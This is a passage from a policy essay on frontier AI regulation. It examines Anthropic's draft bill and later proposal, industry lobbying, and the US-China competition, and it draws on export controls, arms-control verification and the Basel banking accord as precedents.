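The danger would also have to be imminent and able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

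Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that the damage threshold came from California law, that state liability law and federal export controls would remain, and that courts should guard against abuse of a power as large as halting a model. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation in some other way. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

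Cimino's argument for involving a court is reasonable, especially from a company that had lost its best models for nearly 19 days under an order with no published standard. Mowshowitz replies that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model and defend the decision in court afterwards, because some AI disasters may be irreversible. Congress could adopt that procedure and still protect companies from favouritism by requiring a quick hearing.

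The clause on evaluators is harder to defend. According to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder, Anthropic had proposed in June that evaluators have no financial ties to the lab, and that a rating and assignment system stop labs from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Cimino said the draft left out some ideas because they were too new to put into legislative language, but this proposal was four months old. Anthropic had also said in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal system at least as strict.

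In the draft, the company seems to me to be protecting itself from the government more than attacking small rivals. That is still self-interest, and it would have weakened the common rule.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies' earlier lobbying mostly fits the same pattern. In 2023, while Altman was publicly asking for regulation, Time reported that OpenAI had pressed European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The final AI Act doesn't treat them that way. Mistral, a much smaller French developer, also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models, as you would expect if Sacks is right.

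SB 1047 was a better test of what the big companies wanted, because it was stricter than the laws that followed. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules instead. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked California to drop a proposed new regulator and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks.

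Anthropic then endorsed SB 53 in 2025, when it was already publishing safety plans like those the law requires. It has therefore been most enthusiastic about rules that required little more than it was already doing, which is close to Karpf's complaint. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements.

The largest sums have gone to opposing regulation. In 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour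 AI safeguards.

This spending is hard to reconcile with the view that big AI companies in general want regulation in order to keep out small ones. It is particularly hard to reconcile with Brockman's signing of OpenAI's call for shared limits on AI a year later. But it doesn't rule out that Anthropic wants regulation for that reason. Philip Morris's large competitors also fought the tobacco law, which may still have helped Philip Morris.

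Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence for a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where a company influences which problems officials work on, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Interviews can't establish how often companies influence policy in these ways, but the leaked bill two years later fits the experts' concern about weak rules better than it fits the fear that rules will be too strict for newcomers.

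### Five tests of a company's proposal

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but they can read its proposal. Five questions help to show whom a rule would benefit:

| | October draft | November proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it constrain the sponsor's current plans? | Only if the government can show a court an imminent catastrophe | Yes, through compulsory waits and a power to stop training |
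| Who is exempt? | Models below 10^25 calculations | Not settled |
| Who picks and pays the auditors? | Labs pick evaluators, who certify themselves | Agencies or licensed testers do the tests, but who pays embedded evaluators is not settled |
| Does liability remain? | Yes, under state law | Yes |
| Can newcomers comply? | Hard for small firms near the threshold | Depends on where the threshold is |

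**The sponsor's plans.** Amodei's November proposal would bind Anthropic much more tightly than the October draft would. The compulsory wait would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one, and the government could stop an Anthropic training run without proving that the danger was imminent. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a "license to train".

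A company can benefit from supporting a rule that constrains it, if the rule constrains its competitors more. Amodei would rather block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards than cap the computing power that labs use for research. If Anthropic has the best safeguards, it will be the first company allowed past each threshold. That would give it a commercial advantage, but a competitor could remove that advantage by improving its own safeguards, which the rule is meant to encourage.

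Amodei's outline applies to frontier companies, which a bill would have to define. If Congress copied the 10^25 figure from the October draft and added no condition on size, Sacks's criticism would be largely correct. A condition like SB 27's would mostly answer it. The bill would also need to specify how it treats open-weight models, where Anthropic's interests differ most from its competitors'.

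Licensed testers are a clear improvement on self-certified ones. Evaluators embedded in the labs are a harder problem because they would work beside people who earn much more. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one, and that an evaluator whom the lab paid well would depend on the lab. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

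Karpf was writing about the voluntary version of the scheme, and he accepts that supervisors inside banks can work because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. The pay problem is fairly cheap to solve. An agency could choose the evaluators, pay them itself with money collected from the lab, and bar them from working at the lab for a few years afterwards. Twenty evaluators on $400,000 each would cost $8 million a year, or 0.016 percent of a lab's revenue if that revenue were $50 billion.

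**Liability.** The November proposal passes this test, so Anthropic would not be accepting a new rule in exchange for legal protection. Unlike the October draft, it would also leave states mostly free to pass stricter rules.

A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford $10 million of paperwork, but it may not be able to withstand a long delay. If officials took six months to assess a first-time applicant and two weeks for a familiar lab, the rule would protect incumbents even if the test were fair and there were no fee. Congress could set the same deadline for every applicant and require the agency to publish how long each one waited.

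These tests check who benefits from a rule, so a rule could pass all of them and still be useless. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks why the government would be any better than developers at judging when AI is safe, since Amodei admits that even developers understand very little of what happens inside their models.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". OpenAI's own proposal, published the same day, names no role for government. If the plan mainly protected large labs, the others should be eager to support it.

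### Does the sponsor's motive matter?

A rule can be good even if its sponsors are self-interested. The pottery owners wanted protection from their competitors, and the law they asked for also shortened children's working hours. Opponents of AI regulation have interests too, so dismissing self-interested arguments would mean dismissing nearly everyone's. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that want to avoid compliance costs.

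The labs' own argument also implies that they would gain from a common rule, so we can't infer from Anthropic's potential gain whether it is acting honestly.

Considering a company's motive helps identify which clauses to check. A frontier lab that wanted an advantage would probably ask for a low compute threshold, a friendly auditor, weak enforcement or requirements that open-weight developers can't meet. Congress could change those clauses and see how Anthropic responds. A company that mainly wanted safety should still support a bill with a higher threshold and evaluators it doesn't choose, while one that mainly wanted an advantage would have less reason to.

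## Can one country's rules work when rivals abroad are not bound?

A rule that favoured no American company could still favour a Chinese one, because Congress can make every lab in California wait but has no such power over DeepSeek or Alibaba. Many people who accept the rest of the labs' argument reject premise 6 for this reason.

China hawks argue that the United States would make things worse by slowing down alone. Chinese labs already work near the frontier, so they would reach each dangerous capability anyway, and no American regulator could inspect the lab that got there first. The United States would lose the military and economic benefits of leading, along with much of its influence over any later agreement. If AI speeds up its own development, the new leader might also gain a permanent lead.

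The Trump administration took roughly this position in autumn 2026. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

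### An old argument against regulation

Technology companies and their allies have also cited competition with China to oppose rules that had little to do with AI safety. The AI Now Institute's timeline, *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, lists such statements from 2017 to 2023. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2018 that privacy rights would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones, and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar case against antitrust action the next year. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust law would help China, and within a week the press revealed that they had ties to the big technology companies. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, wrongly predicted in 2017 that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and be better by 2025.

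Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". The policy makes sense only if unregulated speed produces a lasting lead, if rules slow innovation a lot, and if racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so any advantage gained through lax rules would soon disappear. But if leads disappear that quickly, a careful country also has little time before its rivals pass it.

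Abiri's claim about the burden of rules is better supported, at least for some rules. Publishing a safety plan hardly slows a lab down. By one recent estimate, the United States has seven times China's computing capacity. If monitoring added 20 percent to the computing needed for all of every American lab's work, as OpenAI's monitoring does where it is used, the effective advantage would still be nearly six to one. The China objection is therefore weak against disclosure rules and most safety floors, but much stronger against speed limits, because they slow labs down on purpose.

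### How long the lead would last

That estimate of computing capacity comes from Dan Wang, who puts the American lead at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure, while Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several months or more".

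Chinese state media prefer to compare test scores. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap was about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Abiri had cited a gap of 2 percent in 2025, so the two figures must come from different measures. Percentages are also hard to convert into time, because the last few points on a test may take months to gain.

Suppose American labs lead Chinese labs by eight months, and must wait three months before using each new generation of models to help build the next. If American research stops during each wait and Chinese labs don't slow down, the lead falls to five months after the first wait and two months after the second, and Chinese labs pull ahead during the third.

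Until then, the rule still does some good. Chinese labs are further than American ones from the most dangerous capabilities, so an American delay postpones the day when anyone has them. A country can use its lead this way to make time for safety work, but it can't do so again once the lead is gone.

The example probably overstates how much of a lead a waiting period would use up. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to cause a delay of about four months, which would cut an eight-month lead to about four. If the delay grew in proportion, a 90-day wait would use up about six months, enough to erase a six-month lead. The wait would use up less of the lead than in the example only because it would slow research less, so it would also give safety researchers less time.

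### If Chinese progress depends on American progress

Chinese labs learn from American ones, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. They can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lifland and colleagues point out that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

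Let *c* be the share of each month's American delay that also delays the Chinese labs. With a lead of *L* months and a wait of *w* months, the lead after *n* generations is

*L* − *nw*(1 − *c*),

and the longest total delay before the rival catches up is *L*/(1 − *c*). For the eight-month lead and three-month wait, this gives:

| Share of the delay that also slows the rival | Lead after one generation | After two | After three | Total delay before the lead is gone |
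| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 months | 2 months | −1 month | 8 months |
| One quarter | 5.75 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 10.7 months |
| One half | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 16 months |
| Three quarters | 7.25 | 6.5 | 5.75 | 32 months |

I know of no good estimate of *c*. It should be high for a lab that mostly copies, because such a lab can catch up but then has nothing left to copy. It could even be negative if an American slowdown drove researchers and investors abroad, or persuaded the Chinese government to spend more.

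Amodei's waiting period might not stop a lab from selling access to its new model. A Chinese lab could then distill the model and use the copy in its own research while the American lab was still waiting.

### Export controls

American export controls slow Chinese labs whether or not American labs pause, so Chinese labs make less progress during any American pause. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but the chip bans were. Liang has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

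The best chip China can buy with a licence, Nvidia's H200, is behind the newest American chips. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* still puts its processing power about 32 percent above that of Huawei's 910C, China's best chip at the time. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that they were probably many years behind.

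Chinese companies could get round the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also restricts shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that data centres abroad serving Chinese companies must now identify who uses their chips.

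Smuggling may be harder to stop. Feith (2026) told senators in June that smuggling and loopholes appeared to have let through vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that labs increasingly improve their models through more efficient algorithms, which customs officers cannot intercept.

Export controls can support a domestic rule but not replace it. American labs are only a few months apart, so without a common rule they would probably use a longer lead over China to keep racing each other. The controls also benefit Anthropic commercially, since they weaken its foreign competitors and cost it little.

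### Access to a large market

A government can also bind foreign companies by setting conditions for selling in its market. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the European Union, whose standards companies often follow elsewhere. Europe is too large a market for most companies to give up, and making one product for the whole world is often cheaper than making two. For example, when the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers everywhere.

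A company's threat to leave isn't always credible. In May 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to go. OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice.

European AI rules will probably have the most effect abroad on precautions that labs take during training, because training a separate model for each market is expensive. A lab can easily turn a filter on in Europe and off elsewhere. Controlling access to its market also gives Europe little influence over a model that a Chinese lab uses only internally or sells only in China, and an open-weight model can reach European users even if its developer has no business there.

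Chinese labs do face rules at home. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their models and pass a security assessment with a strong focus on political content. These rules show that Beijing will burden its AI industry for the sake of control, but not that it would accept slower AI development.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for wider cooperation. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue to begin in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI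 safety* (2026). Bessent expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second promise is much narrower than the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

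None of these reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, although the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to discuss the pace. An incident channel could still make a slowdown easier to agree on later. Players in the assurance game lack trust in each other, and a country that promptly reported its own accidents would give the other some reason to trust it.

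### Why China might refuse to slow down

Amodei wants both to restrict China's access to chips and to reach an agreement with it. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that these aims conflict if the restrictions are permanent.

The argument starts from China's position. China has fewer chips than the United States, so its best hope of catching up is a breakthrough in algorithms, which AI that does AI research could help it find. If the United States offered a treaty that limited such research but left the chip controls in place, China would do better to refuse and keep racing. By accepting, it would give up its best chance of catching up while America's advantage in chips kept growing.

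The institute therefore proposes a trade in which the United States would give China equal access to chips and both would slow down. It compares this to Cold War nuclear treaties, which left the two superpowers with roughly equal forces. It wants Washington to keep the controls until there is a deal, because the offer to lift them gives Washington leverage.

This reasoning depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. Suppose each government values being first at 10 points, equality at 6, being second at 2 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that a deal would remove the danger of catastrophe. If China has a one in five chance of winning, racing is worth 3.6 points to it, ignoring the danger. A deal that kept it second would be worth only 2, so it should refuse unless it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 44 percent. A deal on equal terms would be worth 6, so it should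 accept however small the danger.

The United States would find equality harder to accept. Its four in five chance of winning makes racing worth 8.4 points, so it should agree to equality only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above about 29 percent. These numbers are invented, but the side that expects to win does have to fear the race more before it will give up its lead. The institute concedes that its proposal will meet significant resistance.

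Long-term restrictions might also make conflict more likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American labs were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The essay also cites Amodei's own 2017 warning that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

### Checking that both sides comply

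Even if two governments both wanted a deal, each would need to know whether the other was keeping it. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use so much electricity, and inspectors could count the chips inside. Inspectors would have much more trouble finding out whether a lab was using AI to improve its algorithms. That would take something like evaluators embedded in the lab, whom the host country might well treat as spies.

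Arms control is an encouraging precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They watched the gates for missiles of a forbidden size, without needing to see the engineers' designs. But a file of model weights is much easier to hide than a missile.

A treaty also needs a penalty for cheating, and no court can fine China or the United States. If the United States delivered chips to China in instalments, it could stop as soon as China cheated, though it couldn't take back those already delivered. If the United States cheated, China could go back to developing AI at full speed, using the extra chips it had received. American negotiators would have to weigh that risk before agreeing to the first delivery.

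### How banks got a common rule

Banking regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. American banks complained that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because Japan let them hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. A stricter American rule would have made American banks safer but helped Japanese banks take their business.

In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard. Foreign banks had reason to fear that the two countries would apply it to them, and no large international bank could do without both New York and London. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the main industrial countries, adopted the Basel Accord. One of its stated aims was to reduce competitive inequality between countries' banks.

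The 1988 Basel accord set a minimum for international banks, which were to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. A bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company, $4 for a $100 mortgage, and none for a $100 loan to a rich country's government. In a 1999 study for the Basel Committee, Patricia Jackson and colleagues found that the average ratio at major banks had risen from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. Some banks would probably have raised more capital anyway after the losses of the 1980s. The accord wasn't legally binding, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

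Banks soon found ways to satisfy the formula without becoming safer. They had to hold $4 million of capital against a promise to lend a company $100 million if the promise lasted more than a year, but none if it was shorter, so they sold 364-day promises. Because every company loan required the same 8 percent in capital, banks also had a reason to sell their safest loans and keep riskier ones that earned more interest. Hal Scott and Shinsaku Iwahara argued in 1994 that the accord had not made competition equal either, because differences in tax, accounting and government support for banks still mattered too much.

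AI labs could work around a pact in similar ways. If each new model triggered a wait, a lab might present a much stronger model as an update to an old one. A limit on computing power would encourage labs to train just below it.

The Basel Accord worked as well as it did partly because each country supervised its own banks and could read the published accounts of foreign banks. AI labs publish nothing comparable. The United States and Britain could also threaten to keep foreign banks out of markets they needed. The United States has less left to withhold from China, because its export controls already deny China the best chips. A wider pact could still give countries a reason to join by restricting trade in chips with those that stayed out, as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

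Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would have the advantage of including China from the start, because China belongs to the G20. But the G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant government could block or weaken the compact. The G20 also can't bind its members, so a country could sign the compact and then ignore it without penalty. The compact's main duties, disclosure and independent checks, would not limit the speed of AI development, but they might get governments to agree on what counts as a serious incident or a proper test. The Basel bank regulators similarly had to agree on what counted as capital before their 8 percent minimum meant anything.
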